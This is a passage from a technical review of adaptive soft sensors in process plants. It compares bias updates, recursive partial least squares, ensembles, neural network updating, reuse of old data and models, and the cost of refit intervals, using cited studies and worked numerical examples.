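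Slopes need a longer window than the constant does. The uncertainty of a fitted slope is about σ/(s√N), where s is the standard deviation of the input within the window. In the catalyst reactor, conversion rises by about 0.008 per degree. With laboratory noise of 0.01 and a temperature that varies by 2 °C, nine samples determine this slope to within about 0.0017, or 20%, and 30 samples to within 0.0009. But an estimate from 30 daily samples lags the drift in the constant by 15 days. A window long enough for the slopes is too long for the constant, which is a reason to refit the slopes rarely and update the bias after every sample.

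*On robust and adaptive soft sensors* (Kadlec, 2009), a thesis written with the chemical company Evonik, describes one algorithm with a similar division. Some of its five adaptation mechanisms run on every sample and need no stored data, while the more complex ones start only when accuracy falls below a set level.

As Funatsu's classification implied, moving windows suit slow changes but not abrupt ones, because after an abrupt change the window holds both old and new data for a while. The right window length depends on how fast the plant is changing, which varies. In *Integrating adaptive moving window and just-in-time learning paradigms for soft-sensor design*, Urhan and Alakent adjust the window length to the drift and combine the predictions of the model trained on the window with those of a just-in-time model, reweighting the two for each prediction.

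### Recursive partial least squares

Process inputs are usually so strongly correlated that an ordinary regression can't tell their effects apart. Partial least squares, the method behind the ethane sensor at Oita, avoids this by regressing on a few combinations of the inputs. It doesn't need the individual rows of data to do so, since the two matrices XᵀX and XᵀY, which summarise how inputs vary with each other and with the target, are enough. The recursive version updates these summaries after each sample and recalculates the coefficients:

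(XᵀX)ₖ = λ(XᵀX)ₖ₋₁ + xₖᵀxₖ

(XᵀY)ₖ = λ(XᵀY)ₖ₋₁ + xₖᵀyₖ

The forgetting factor λ sets how much weight old samples keep. At λ = 1, all samples keep their full weight. At λ = 0.9, a sample keeps 35% of its weight after ten more samples, and all the samples together weigh as much as 1/(1 − λ) = 10 new ones. If the model is only a constant, the recursion converges to a bias update with α = 1 − λ.

A batch version replaces the old data with a few rows computed from the old model, multiplies these rows by a forgetting factor λ, stacks them on matching rows from the new batch and fits again. Because λ multiplies the rows, it enters XᵀX as λ², so a value of 0.5 leaves the old data with a quarter of their weight after one batch. Engineers therefore can't reuse a forgetting factor from another paper without checking the formula.

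Chen, Castillo and colleagues, in *Soft Sensor Model Maintenance*, tested the sample-by-sample version on three distillation columns in an industrial process. The plant recorded 61 process variables every hour, and the soft sensor used four of them. The laboratory measured the product's quality about every six hours. They fitted the model to 735 laboratory samples from 13 months and ran it on 750 samples from the next 15 months. Their own method refitted the model only when a separate statistic showed a lasting mismatch, which happened ten times.

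| Method | Typical error (root mean square) | Average error in % |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.750 | 15.8 |
| Ten updates | 0.644 | 12.9 |
| Recursive partial least squares, λ = 0.9 | 0.630 | 11.6 |

Recursive updating was the most accurate, but ten refits achieved almost 90% of its reduction in typical error. The recursive model's coefficients also swung strongly and sometimes changed sign, which Chen and colleagues could not explain physically. The forgetting factor may be the reason. With λ = 0.9 and a sample every six hours, the model's effective memory is about ten samples, or two and a half days, which is very little data for estimating four slopes. The predictions can still be good because errors in the slopes largely cancel as long as the inputs stay near their recent values.

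Recursive partial least squares suits incremental drift in a plant with many correlated inputs. It does not require storing old data or refitting the model to it.

### Ensembles

An ensemble keeps several models, often called experts, and combines their predictions:

ŷ = Σ vᵢ ŷᵢ

The weights vᵢ can depend on the experts' recent accuracy or on the region where the inputs lie. New data can change the experts, their weights, or the list of experts. This flexibility helps with mixed drift, and with gradual drift in the strict sense, where old and new conditions alternate.

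Bakirov, Gabrys and Fay (2016), in *Multiple Adaptive Mechanisms for Data-driven Soft Sensors*, compared these options on three data sets from Evonik. The first has 5,867 rows from a year of a reactor's operation, and the target is catalyst activity. The second has 2,820 rows on nitrogen oxides in the exhaust of a thermal oxidiser. The third has 1,219 rows from almost seven months of an industrial drier's operation, and the target is the moisture left in the product. Each expert was a partial least squares model. Data arrived in batches, and after each batch the system could do nothing, add the batch to the existing experts with or without forgetting, recalculate the experts' weights, or create a new expert.

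Their best strategy chose among these options by cross-validation, testing each one on parts of the newest batch that were not used to fit it. When the next batch arrived, the strategy also checked which option would have predicted that batch best, and went back to that version of the model before updating again. The table gives the mean absolute errors for the smallest batches.

| Strategy | Catalyst, batches of 50 | Oxidiser, batches of 30 | Drier, batches of 50 (millionths) |
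|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.310 | 0.675 | 768 |
| Add each batch, no forgetting | 0.138 | 0.602 | 9 |
| Add each batch, with forgetting | 0.023 | 0.464 | 30 |
| Refit to the newest batch alone | 0.024 | 0.459 | 59 |
| Forget and add an expert every time | 0.035 | 0.441 | 41 |
| Choose each time, with revision | 0.018 | 0.415 | 7 |
| Best choice with knowledge of the next batch | 0.015 | 0.373 | 3 |

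On the catalyst data, almost all of the improvement came from forgetting old data in some form. Adding new data without forgetting left an error of 0.138, while either a plain forgetting factor or a refit to the newest batch reduced it to about 0.024. The elaborate strategy reduced the error by another 0.005. On the drier, which hardly changed, forgetting tripled the error compared with accumulating data.

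These results apply only partly to an ordinary plant. The model that never changed was trained on only the first 50 rows, about three days of the catalyst data, so a soft sensor fitted to months of history would probably have degraded less. Every row also had a true value because the catalyst activity was simulated, whereas a plant with one laboratory sample a day would need seven weeks to fill a batch of 50. Errors grew with batch size, and the lowest error among the strategies a plant could use was 0.018 for batches of 50, 0.028 for 100 and 0.049 for 200.

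The drier's target ranged over roughly 20 units, yet even the model that was never updated had an average error below 0.001. Laboratory moisture measurements are seldom that precise, so the inputs may contain something very close to the target. The drier results do show that a stable process needs almost no updating, but the methods' errors differ too little for their ranking to matter.

### Updating part of a neural network

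A neural network has far more weights than a plant has recent laboratory samples. Hammond and colleagues argue that changing a small share of the weights should be enough to follow slow drift. At each new data point, their method calculates how strongly the current error depends on each weight, selects the weights with the strongest influence, and updates only those with an extended Kalman filter. For a network with one output, the update is:

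K = P H / (HᵀP H + R)

w ← w + K e

P ← (I − K Hᵀ) P + Q

Here w stands for the selected weights, H for the sensitivity of the output to them, and e for the measured value minus the current prediction. P describes the uncertainty about the weights, R the noise in the measurement, and Q how much the weights may change between samples. The middle line has the form of a bias update, in which the new value is the old value plus a gain times an error. If the only weight were a constant, the gain K would settle at a fixed α with α²/(1 − α) = Q/R, so a ratio of 0.05 gives the familiar α = 0.2. With more weights, the filter computes a separate gain for each and makes larger corrections to the more uncertain ones.

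They compared this with fine-tuning, which restarts ordinary training from the current weights. Fine-tuning began whenever the error passed a threshold and in most cases used at most the last 50 minutes of data. All the tests used simulated systems. On the toy system described earlier, the mean absolute error over the test was 0.122 without updates, 0.0028 with fine-tuning and 0.0009 with the filter. Updating a single weight at a time, out of 41, did as well as updating all of them. The larger cases gave these mean squared errors, on data scaled to a variance of 1:

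| Simulated change | No update | Fine-tuning, all weights | Kalman filter, all weights | Kalman filter, top 5% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, rate constant rises | 0.736 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Diabetic patient, insulin sensitivity falls | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| Refinery cracker, heat exchanger fouls | 0.779 | 0.176 | 0.168 | 0.174 |
| Refinery cracker, pressure drop rises | 58.4 | 0.300 | 0.445 | 0.342 |
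| Refinery cracker, flow sensor drifts | 0.200 | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.167 |

For the fouled exchanger, every updating method removed more than three quarters of the error, with little difference between methods. Fine-tuning did better than the filter for the pressure drop, which changed drastically and then stayed at its new value. This difference is consistent with the filter's assumption of slow drift.

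The evidence that updating a few weights is enough is weaker than the toy system suggests. In the reactor case, updating all the weights, the top 5% and the top 1% gave errors identical to five digits, so the selection may not have taken effect. In the patient case, updating only the top 5% nearly tripled the error. The patient case is also a poor test of drift repair because the model had not degraded without updates. Its error was 0.060 during the drift and 0.063 on its own training data. The filter evidently improved a model that had not been fully trained.

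In the flow-sensor case, the sensor had begun to give wrong readings while the process stayed the same. Both methods lowered the measured error by teaching the network to predict the faulty readings, which made it less accurate about the actual process. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend combining updates with fault detection.

### Correcting a frozen network

Some plants validate a soft sensor before relying on it, and changing its weights also puts that validation in doubt. Zong and colleagues' method, ROAM, avoids this by freezing the network and correcting only its output. It resembles a bias update but uses five numbers instead of one, each for a source of error that its language model checks for in the shift logs. A linear formula converts the five numbers into a correction that depends on the network's internal state, so the correction can vary with operating conditions.

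At the start of each operating interval, the language model reads the logs and gives a direction, a strength and a confidence for each source. Direction times strength gives the starting value, and the lower the confidence, the more easily later data can change it. Each delayed true value then updates the five numbers through a Kalman filter, and process signals update some of them in a similar way. Finally, limits shrink the correction when the five numbers are uncertain or far from the values seen in training. If little evidence supports a correction, the output returns to that of the frozen network.

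Zong and colleagues used the mineral thickener to test how much each part contributes. "Hidden shifts" are changes that barely appear in the inputs, such as a failure in dosing the chemical that makes the solids settle. "Visible shifts" are sustained high or low loads from upstream. The errors are mean absolute errors multiplied by 1,000.

| What the system used | Hidden shifts | Visible shifts |
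|---|---|---|
| Frozen network only | 22.96 | 0.67 |
| Delayed true values | 20.46 | 0.66 |
| True values and process signals | 18.47 | 0.56 |
| The same, plus the language model (full system) | 18.33 | 0.55 |
| Full system without the limits | 5.31 | 0.73 |

Without the language model, the system still achieved about 97% of its full gain on hidden shifts. Replacing the language model with one from another company changed the errors by at most 5%, because the true values soon outweigh the starting guess. The logs could still matter in the first minutes of an interval, before any true value has arrived, but an average over the whole interval can't show this.

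The limits had a much larger effect. Without them, the error on hidden shifts fell from 18.3 to 5.3, so the limits prevented most of the achievable improvement. They also prevented overcorrection on visible shifts, where the error would otherwise have risen above that of the frozen network. An engineer can't know in advance which kind of shift is coming, and might well accept the limits if a harmful correction would be worse for the plant than a persistent error. Even with the limits, the method increased the error under instrument faults for two of the seven base models.

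Fine-tuning the whole network on the same task left the hidden-shift error at 22.90, close to its starting value, but gave the lowest error on visible shifts, 0.48 compared with 0.55 for ROAM. Bounded correction therefore suits the early stage of a hidden change, when few true values are available and there has not yet been time to refit the model.

### What forgetting erases

All these methods evaluate the model on the plant's current operating conditions. A well-controlled plant runs in a narrow range, sometimes for months, and its data contain little information about any other range. An updating method that forgets old data will therefore replace the model's broad knowledge with knowledge of that range alone. The errors stay small until conditions change, so nobody notices the loss before then.

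Suppose engineers fitted a straight-line soft sensor for the catalyst reactor to a year of daily laboratory values, with noise of 0.01 and a temperature that varied by 5 °C. The true slope is about 0.008 per degree, and they know it to within 0.0001. The plant then holds the temperature steady to within 0.5 °C while recursive updates run with λ = 0.9. After 60 samples the slope's uncertainty is still only 0.0006, because the temperature varied so much more in the old data that they dominate the estimate despite their small remaining weight. After 100 samples that weight is negligible and the uncertainty is about 0.004. If the plant now raises the temperature by 10 °C, the conversion should rise by about 8 percentage points, but the soft sensor could easily predict a rise anywhere between 0 and 16. With this much uncertainty, the sign changes that Chen and colleagues saw in their coefficients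 are unsurprising.

The calculation assumes that temperature varies independently of conversion. If operators adjust temperature in response to laboratory values, the fitted slope is also biased, as in the earlier reactor example, and more data from the same narrow range would not correct it.

Forgetting does even more harm when the model has the wrong form, even without noise. It affects the straight line fitted to y = x² in the same way as importance weighting, but more severely. If the plant stays between x = 0.9 and x = 1 and the model forgets all other data, the line's typical error in that range falls from about 0.12 to less than 0.001, so a check on recent samples would show a large improvement. At x = 0, however, the new line predicts −0.90, while the true value is 0.

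Published tests contain evidence of this over-adaptation. The oxidiser data of Bakirov and colleagues contain extreme values about every five batches, and the strategy that applied forgetting and added an expert every time often had larger errors just afterwards, because it had fitted itself to the extremes. Fine-tuning may have failed on the simulated patient for the same reason, because blood sugar behaves differently after a meal than at night, and 50 minutes of data cover only one part of the day. Most tests can't reveal the problem, because they score each model only on the data that come next. Hammond and colleagues say they are not concerned with performance on past data. They expect that updating few weights will preserve older knowledge, but they did not test this.

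One remedy is to keep some old data in every refit. Chen and colleagues updated their model ten times, each time combining 20 new samples with 20 taken at even intervals from the original training set. The resulting coefficients were more stable than those from recursive updating. They also blocked updates while T² or Q showed abnormal conditions, so that the model would not be fitted to temporary disturbances. They chose 20 because it gave the best predictions in this case study, so another plant would need its own value.

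Old samples widen the range of operating conditions the data cover, but some are no longer accurate. For example, a fresh catalyst might give a conversion of 0.80 at 350 °C, but only 0.68 once its activity has fallen to 0.7. Including the old record in a refit biases the model towards the fresh catalyst's behaviour. If the recent data contain no samples at 350 °C, leaving the old record out removes the only information about that temperature.

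A model that includes some physics can avoid this choice. In the conversion formula y = 1 − exp(−a·kτ), only the activity a has changed, and samples from 365 °C alone are enough to estimate it. With a = 0.7, the formula gives the right conversion of 0.90 at 380 °C, where the plant has never run with this catalyst. The fresh-catalyst model gives 0.96 there, and the same model with a bias update of −0.10 gives 0.86. This benefit lasts only while the formula remains valid. If a new side reaction begins, the refitted a will include its effect, and the soft sensor will again be right at 365 °C and wrong elsewhere.

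## Reusing old data and models when conditions return

A soft sensor that adapts only by discounting old data has to relearn every condition that comes back. Suppose a polymer plant makes grade A, then grade B for 30 days, then grade A again, and the laboratory measures one sample a day. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the last sample from the first grade A run has about 4% of its original weight when the grade returns. Samples from six months earlier have almost none.

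A longer memory doesn't solve the problem. Keeping half of a sample's weight after a year requires a forgetting factor of about 0.998. If the model is only a constant, this is a bias update with a gain of 0.0019, and a drift of 0.05σ a day would leave it 26σ behind the plant.

Relearning a condition adds less average error the longer that condition lasts. Suppose the two grades need corrections that differ by 0.10 and the soft sensor uses a daily bias update with a gain of 0.2. If grade A runs for ten days, the error averages 0.045. If it runs for a year, the average is 0.0014, which is too small to justify storing old conditions.

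### Is a returning condition the old one?

Product grades and seasons return, and so does the clean state after maintenance, but none of them returns exactly.

| Condition | What returns | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Product grade | Recipe and set-points | Catalyst activity, fouling, feedstock |
| Season | Temperature of air and cooling water | A further year of ageing and repairs |
| Cleaned equipment | Most of the heat transfer or flow | Deposits that survived the cleaning |
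| New catalyst | Activity close to 1 | Small differences between catalyst batches |

An old model can be useful even when the returning conditions don't match its training data exactly. Suppose the catalyst in the reactor example has decayed to an activity of 0.7 and the soft sensor has been updated to match. Maintenance staff load a new batch with an activity of 0.95 and restart the reactor at 350 °C. The true conversion is 0.783. The current soft sensor predicts 0.676, while the old fresh-catalyst model predicts 0.80. Switching back to the old model cuts the error from 0.107 to 0.017, and a bias update can remove the rest. With laboratory noise of 0.01, four daily samples are enough to show that the new batch differs from the original fresh catalyst.

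A more general test comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, who store old data in segments and need to know whether a new segment S belongs with a stored set C. They calculate

D = (error on S of a model built from C) − (error on S of a model built from S itself)

and merge the two if D is at most 0.02. To keep the second error honest, they build the model on one half of S, test it on the other half, and then swap the halves. By this test, a cleaned unit counts as the old one if the old data predict it almost as well as its own data do. The test separated matching from non-matching segments perfectly on 144 pairs, but those came from artificial streams whose conditions contradicted each other sharply. A heat exchanger that is 95% clean would be a harder case. Segments also needed at least 300 labelled rows, which is most of a year of daily laboratory values.

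### Storing descriptions and recalling them

Widmer and Kubat's program FLORA3 was an early method for recalling old concepts. It describes the concept in its window of recent examples by lists of attribute combinations, some of which match only positive examples and some only negative ones. While its predictions are stable, it saves the current description. When it suspects drift, it shrinks the window and searches the saved descriptions in three steps:

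1. Find the saved description that best fits the examples now in the window.
2. Reset that description's counts and recalculate them from the window.
3. Compare the result with the current description, and switch if the recalled one fits better.

The second step matters for plants because it starts from the old description, which recent data can then correct, much as a bias update would correct the fresh-catalyst model.

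Wu and colleagues built a modern version that stores labelled rows of data instead of rules. Their predictor is a neural network pretrained on many small data sets. It predicts new cases from a set of labelled rows without changing its weights, so replacing the rows is enough to adapt it. When an old concept returned in their artificial streams, using a window of the latest rows gave 17% to 51% accuracy over the next five batches, while using rows saved from the concept's earlier appearance gave at least 99%. Emptying the window at each detected change gave 81% to 88%, so keeping outdated rows was worse than discarding them.

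They also worked out how much recall is worth. Let a condition last for J batches of B labelled examples, let a(n) be the accuracy after n new examples, and let a_old be the accuracy from the stored data. The average gain from recall over relearning is then

(1/J) Σ max(0, a_old − a(jB)), for j from 1 to J − 1

plus a term of at most 1/J for the first batch. The formula assumes that each stored set contains a single condition and that recent errors clearly show which set is best. The gain is large when relearning is slow and shrinks as the condition lasts longer. Some of their artificial concepts took 50 examples to learn, and the hardest took more than 1,000. At one laboratory value a day, that is seven weeks and almost three years, so scarce labels strengthen the case for recall in plants.

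The benefit was much smaller on recorded data. Across 29 real streams, the full method averaged 83.8% accuracy, against 83.3% for a window of the latest 1,000 rows. A window of 3,000 rows, which took less than half the computing time, was more accurate than a close variant of the method on 21 of the 29 streams. The memory helped most on a few streams that changed sharply or followed a daily cycle.

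Each stored segment also has to come from a single concept. When Wu and colleagues shifted the change points by 200 rows, many of the fixed 500-row segments mixed two concepts, and a gain of 3.1 percentage points over emptying the window became a loss of 3.7. Plants can use production schedules to find when each grade started, but engineers should still leave out data from the transition hours between grades.

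### One model per operating mode

When the current operating condition is known, a plant can keep a separate model for each condition and switch between them. In a survey of Japanese companies reported by Kano and Ogawa, engineers most often named switching between several linear models as a way to help model predictive controllers cope with changes and nonlinearity (28% of answers).

Separate models can disagree at the moment of switching. Takeuchi, Nishino and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised Approach to Soft Sensor Modeling for Fault Detection in Industrial Systems*, studied this at Fujitsu with a soft sensor that estimated how much refrigerant had leaked from air conditioners that switch between heating and cooling. They had one laboratory test with known leaks for each mode, and unlabelled records from two units in service that experts had judged to be leaking.

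Switching the machine from heating to cooling doesn't change how much refrigerant it holds, so the leak estimates just before and just after a switch should agree. Takeuchi and colleagues added this as a constraint when fitting the two models, which lets each switch help fit them even in records where nobody measured the leak. They took the constraint from one unit and tested the resulting models on the other.

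| Model | Fit error, heating | Fit error, cooling | Jump at a switch, first unit | Jump at a switch, second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for both modes | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.994 | 0.641 |
| One model per mode | 0.308 | 0.200 | 0.557 | 0.734 |
| One model per mode, with the constraint | 0.348–0.382 | 0.325–0.347 | 0.104 | 0.209 |

Separate models fitted the laboratory tests best, but in service their estimates jumped by more than their typical fit error. An engineer could have mistaken such a jump for a sudden leak. The constraint made the fit worse but the jumps much smaller. The fit errors come from the same tests that supplied the training data, so the jumps are a better guide to performance in service.

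The same reasoning applies to a plant that makes several grades, because changing the recipe doesn't renew the catalyst. Suppose engineers stored a model for grade A when the catalyst was fresh, and the plant returns to grade A after the activity has fallen to 0.8. At 350 °C the stored model predicts a conversion of 0.80, but the true value is 0.72. If the plant made grade B in between, engineers can estimate the activity from grade B's laboratory samples and use it in the grade A model, which then predicts 0.72 from the first hour. Storing a separate model for every combination of grade and activity would need far more data.

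### Just-in-time models

Just-in-time modeling can reuse old data without a list of modes. The plant keeps a database of past inputs with their laboratory values. Whenever it needs an estimate, the software finds the stored cases most similar to the current readings, fits a small model to them, makes one prediction and usually discards the model. When an old condition returns, the software can use the data from it as soon as the search finds those cases.

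The results then depend on how similarity is measured. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the inputs. In *Correlation-Based Pattern Recognition and Its Application to Adaptive Soft-Sensor Design*, Fujiwara, Kano and Hasebe argue that the relations between the variables matter more, because ageing changes those relations.

The heat exchanger from the earlier example shows why. It warms its cold stream by 0.6 of the inlet temperature difference when clean and by 0.5 when fouled. Suppose the difference is now 100 °C and the warming is 50 °C, so the exchanger is fouled. The database contains a clean case at 90 °C with 54 °C of warming, and a fouled case at 130 °C with 65 °C. The clean case is about 11 °C from the current reading and the fouled case about 34 °C, so a search by distance picks the clean one. But the current reading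 lies exactly on the line through the fouled records, so its Q statistic is 0 for that line and about 74 for the line through the clean records. A search by correlation therefore picks the fouled records.

The original correlation-based method divides the past into periods and uses the period whose relations best fit the current reading. Fujiwara and colleagues developed a version that can also combine cases from several machines:

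1. Subtract the current reading from every stored case, so that the current reading becomes the origin.
2. Find pairs of cases that lie almost on a straight line through the origin. Such pairs probably share the current reading's relations between variables.
3. Apply principal component analysis to those pairs to find the plane they lie in.
4. Score every stored case by J = wT² + (1 − w)Q, where w is a weight between 0 and 1.
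5. Fit a partial least squares model to the cases with the lowest scores.

They first tested the search alone, on 300 artificial cases from three classes that differed in how five variables were related. About 97% of the 20 cases chosen each time belonged to the right class, compared with 51% to 79% when they searched by distance. The search took 14 milliseconds, compared with 1 millisecond for searching by distance.

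Next they simulated three reactors of the same type, each with its own rate of fouling and catalyst decay and with maintenance every 180 days. The models estimated the reactant concentration in the third and newest reactor over six months, starting 90 days after it began operating and using records from all three. The correlation-based model had a typical error of 0.71 mol per cubic metre and the distance-based model 1.05. The difference can't be attributed to the search alone, because the two methods also used different software to fit their local models.

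Correlation can only help if the hidden variable affects the relations between inputs. It does in the simulated reactors, since a reactor with a fouled cooling surface needs more coolant to hold the same temperature. In the reactor example where temperature is the soft sensor's only input, there are no relations between inputs to compare, so a fresh catalyst looks the same as an aged one.

### The gasoline column at Oita

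In the industrial test, the soft sensor estimated the daily benzene-and-toluene value for the gasoline column at Showa Denko's ethylene plant in Oita. Eight of the sensor's nine inputs came from the column. The ninth was the outlet temperature of the cracking furnace four hours earlier, because material takes about that long to reach the column.

The database initially held records from April 30, 2006 to February 23, 2007, and the test covered the next 300 days. Recursive partial least squares, updated every 24 hours, had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 1.33 percentage points, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the measurements. Its estimates were consistently biased after about day 100, when the plant changed the pressure of a compressor. The correlation-based just-in-time model had an RMSE of 0.90 percentage points and a correlation of 0.83.

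This is good evidence that the method copes with an abrupt change in a real plant, but the baseline looks weak. A recursive model that consists only of a constant and has a forgetting factor of 0.9 retains 12% of a sudden error after 20 samples. The baseline's bias lasted for months despite daily updates, which suggests a much longer memory. A simple bias update might have removed most of the bias within two weeks, but Kano and Ogawa don't compare the two methods with one. They also don't state whether the compressor had run at the new pressure before, so the just-in-time model may have succeeded by using cases from after the change rather than by recalling an old condition.

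Few plants were using the technique at the time. Of the 439 soft sensors in the same survey, 10 were just-in-time models and 293 used ordinary multiple regression. In *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, Kano and Fujiwara (2013) wrote that correlation-based and locally weighted models had been applied successfully in industry, but concluded that a highly accurate soft sensor that needs no maintenance required more research. By 2014, the technique had moved from offline comparison into control loops. In *Long-Term Industrial Applications of Inferential Control System Based on Just-In-Time Soft Sensor*, Seki, Takinami and colleagues (2014) reported on a system that combined a just-in-time soft sensor with model predictive control.

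### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network that continues training on new data alone gets worse at what it learned before, even without a forgetting factor. McCloskey and Cohen described this as catastrophic forgetting in 1989. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), it happens because training on new data changes the same weights that encode the old knowledge.

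For example, a model ŷ = w·x might need w = 1 for grade A and w = 2 for grade B. Training the grade A model on grade B data moves w from 1 to 2 and erases what it learned about grade A. Three families of methods address this problem. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered before, replay mixes old examples into the new training data, and architectural methods give each task its own part of the network.

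For the one-weight model, a penalty as strong as the new data gives w = 1.5, which is wrong for both grades. Replay with equal numbers of old and new examples also gives 1.5. If two conditions require different outputs for the same inputs, the network needs another input, such as the grade, or each condition needs its own model. Replay works when the conditions occupy different parts of the input space.

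Keeping even a small share of the old data can help when old conditions return. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) describes a network that predicts airflow around cars and is then adapted to a new set of designs. Compared with adapting on the new designs alone, keeping 10% of the old training cases cut errors on the old designs by 16% to 21%. Keeping all of them cut errors by 36% to 42%, so the 10% sample gave nearly half the benefit of the full set.

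Stored examples protect a model from forgetting only while they remain in memory. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated drivers on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. One algorithm, which learned from a memory of past steps, kept its skill at the first task until the memory filled at step 1,000,000. New samples then replaced the old ones, and its performance on the first task declined.

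Manufacturers sometimes cannot keep old data because of its volume, governance rules or the limits of existing systems, as Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) note in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*. Their method reconstructs old training examples from the network itself and adds them to the new training data. It relies on a theoretical result that gradient training drives a classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin between classes, so the final weights contain information about the examples. They report large gains on public data sets and on data from a high-volume precision-machining process at Bosch. Since the argument about margins concerns classifiers, it doesn't carry over directly to a soft sensor that estimates a number.

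Forgetting is minor in some industrial tasks. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) benchmarked visual inspection systems on how well they retained earlier products. A method that never changed its main network had no drop in its score, and one that used replay dropped by 0.023 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A frozen network with a small adjustable part may therefore be enough when the frozen part already represents the inputs well.

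### Storage, search and new conditions

Storing old data is rarely a problem for an ordinary soft sensor, since a year of daily laboratory values with 60 inputs each comes to about 22,000 numbers. It becomes a problem for images or fast machine signals, or where company rules require deletion.

Searching takes more computation as the database grows, especially if the method compares pairs. One year of daily cases makes about 66,000 pairs, and ten years make 6.7 million. This is probably manageable for a plant that needs one estimate a minute. The greater risk is that a longer record contains more cases that resemble the current readings but come from a different state of the equipment, or from before someone recalibrated an instrument.

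Wu and colleagues guard against misleading stored data by mixing two predictions, one that draws on that data and one from the recent window alone. They weight each prediction according to how well it has done over roughly the last ten batches. With this safeguard, their method's accuracy was at most 0.25 percentage points below that of the recent window alone on all 29 real streams. Without it, the largest shortfall was 2.3 points.

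Stored data and models come only from conditions the plant has already been in. A just-in-time model will still return an estimate for a new grade, because it uses the most similar stored cases, however different they are. A high score J even for the best cases can serve as a warning, since it means the database has nothing comparable. Until the laboratory has measured the new grade, the estimate is an extrapolation from other grades.

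## Deciding when to update a model, and who does it

When a plant enters a condition that its records don't cover, someone has to collect new data and refit the model. For a soft sensor this takes laboratory samples and an engineer's time, and for a model predictive controller it can take a two-week plant test. Engineers have to weigh this work against the losses from running on an outdated model. The decision is hard for full refits but rarely for bias updates, which take almost no work and can run after every laboratory sample.

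### How often a refit pays

Suppose a refit costs C and removes the model's error, which then grows by r each day. Suppose also that an error of e costs the plant c·e² a day, so that doubling the error quadruples the loss. Over N days the losses add up to c·r²·N³/3, and the average cost per day is

C/N + c·r²·N²/3

The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

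N = (3C / (2cr²))^(1/3)

In a hypothetical plant, a refit costs $10,000, and the model's error grows by 0.02 percentage points a day. An error of one point costs $500 a day, and this daily cost rises with the square of the error. The cheapest interval between refits is then about 42 days. Halving the drift rate lengthens it to about 67 days, which is less than double, because the interval is proportional to the drift rate to the power of −2/3.

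| Days between refits | Refits, $ per day | Losses from drift, $ per day | Total, $ per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 714 | 13 | 727 |
| 30 | 333 | 60 | 393 |
| 42 | 238 | 118 | 356 |
| 60 | 167 | 240 | 407 |
| 84 | 119 | 470 | 589 |

Updating the model at any interval between 30 and 60 days costs at most 15% more than updating at the best interval, so engineers don't need to know the drift rate precisely. If they estimate it at half its true value, they pay 26% more than necessary, and if they estimate it at double, they pay 19% more.

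An engineer can also decide when to refit without estimating r. At the cheapest interval, the losses from drift since the last refit always add up to half the cost of a refit, C/2, which is $5,000 here. The engineer can therefore keep a running total of the losses, excluding those that even a fresh model would cause, and refit when it reaches that amount.

This calculation assumes steady drift and a squared loss. If the plant keeps a safety margin proportional to the expected error, the loss is closer to c·e, and the best interval is √(2C/(cr)), or about 45 days with the same numbers. The formula doesn't apply to sudden changes or to a refit shortly before maintenance. If the unit is due for a cleaning that will make both the old and refitted models wrong, a refit on day 42 is worthwhile only if the cleaning is more than about 19 days away.

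Industrial practitioners describe the same trade-off for advanced process control, their collective name for model predictive controllers, soft sensors and related methods. *Advanced Process Control Optimum Maintenance* (2020) starts from the daily economic benefit of such a system, which shrinks as the process drifts away from the model.

### Measuring the return on an update

Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, treat each update as an investment. The gain is the reduction in prediction error compared with keeping the old model, which they measure by running both models until the next update. The cost covers computing, delayed predictions, labels and data transfer, and the return is the gain divided by the cost. Their example of waste is a plant whose suppliers or sensors change about once a year but whose model updates itself every second, some 30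 million times a year.

One study tested how often to update a model, using eight months of hourly data from a reactor with about 1,000 catalyst-filled tubes. The model was a partial least squares regression that estimated catalyst activity, and the interval between updates ranged from 1 to 240 hours. Updating every hour gave the smallest error, but updating every 54 hours gave the highest return. Adjusting the existing model gave a better return than rebuilding it, because the accuracy was similar and the computing cost was lower.

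The 54-hour interval is not a guide for a plant, because Žliobaitė and colleagues counted only computing and set the cost of labels to zero, although they note that laboratory values are often the main scarce resource in a chemical plant. Refitting a regression with 13 inputs takes very little computing, so including laboratory work and engineers' time would probably lengthen the best interval considerably.

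A ratio can also favour too few updates. With the illustrative numbers above, a single refit halfway through the year saves $243 per dollar spent, while eight evenly spaced refits save only $40 per dollar. Yet the eight refits leave the plant about $700,000 better off over the year than the single refit does. Total cost is the better measure when the gain can be expressed in money, and the ratio is useful when it can't.

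Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, point out that the 2015 framework assesses updates but has no rule for when to make them. They combine the cost of errors and the cost of retraining in one sum and derive an upper limit on the number of retrainings worth making over T periods:

T − √(α/L)

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by what a period would cost if every prediction were wrong, and L is the most that one more period of training data can change the error rate. Suppose retraining costs as much as half a month of entirely wrong predictions (α = 0.5), and a month of newer data changes the error rate by at most one percentage point (L = 0.01). Over a year the limit is 12 − √(0.5/0.01), or 4.9, so at most four retrainings can be worthwhile. If a month of newer data changes the error rate by at most 0.4 points, the limit falls below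 1 and no retraining is worthwhile.

The limit is loose. If the error grew steadily by one point a month in the first case, the cheapest interval would be ten months. Regol and colleagues also concede that general estimates of L are too loose to help. Their practical method uses a record of perhaps 10 to 20 earlier models to forecast the accuracy of the present model and possible replacements. It beat existing methods on seven data sets, all for classification tasks. A plant could build such a record only if it kept its old models and tested each of them on later data.

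### Refitting on a schedule or after an alarm

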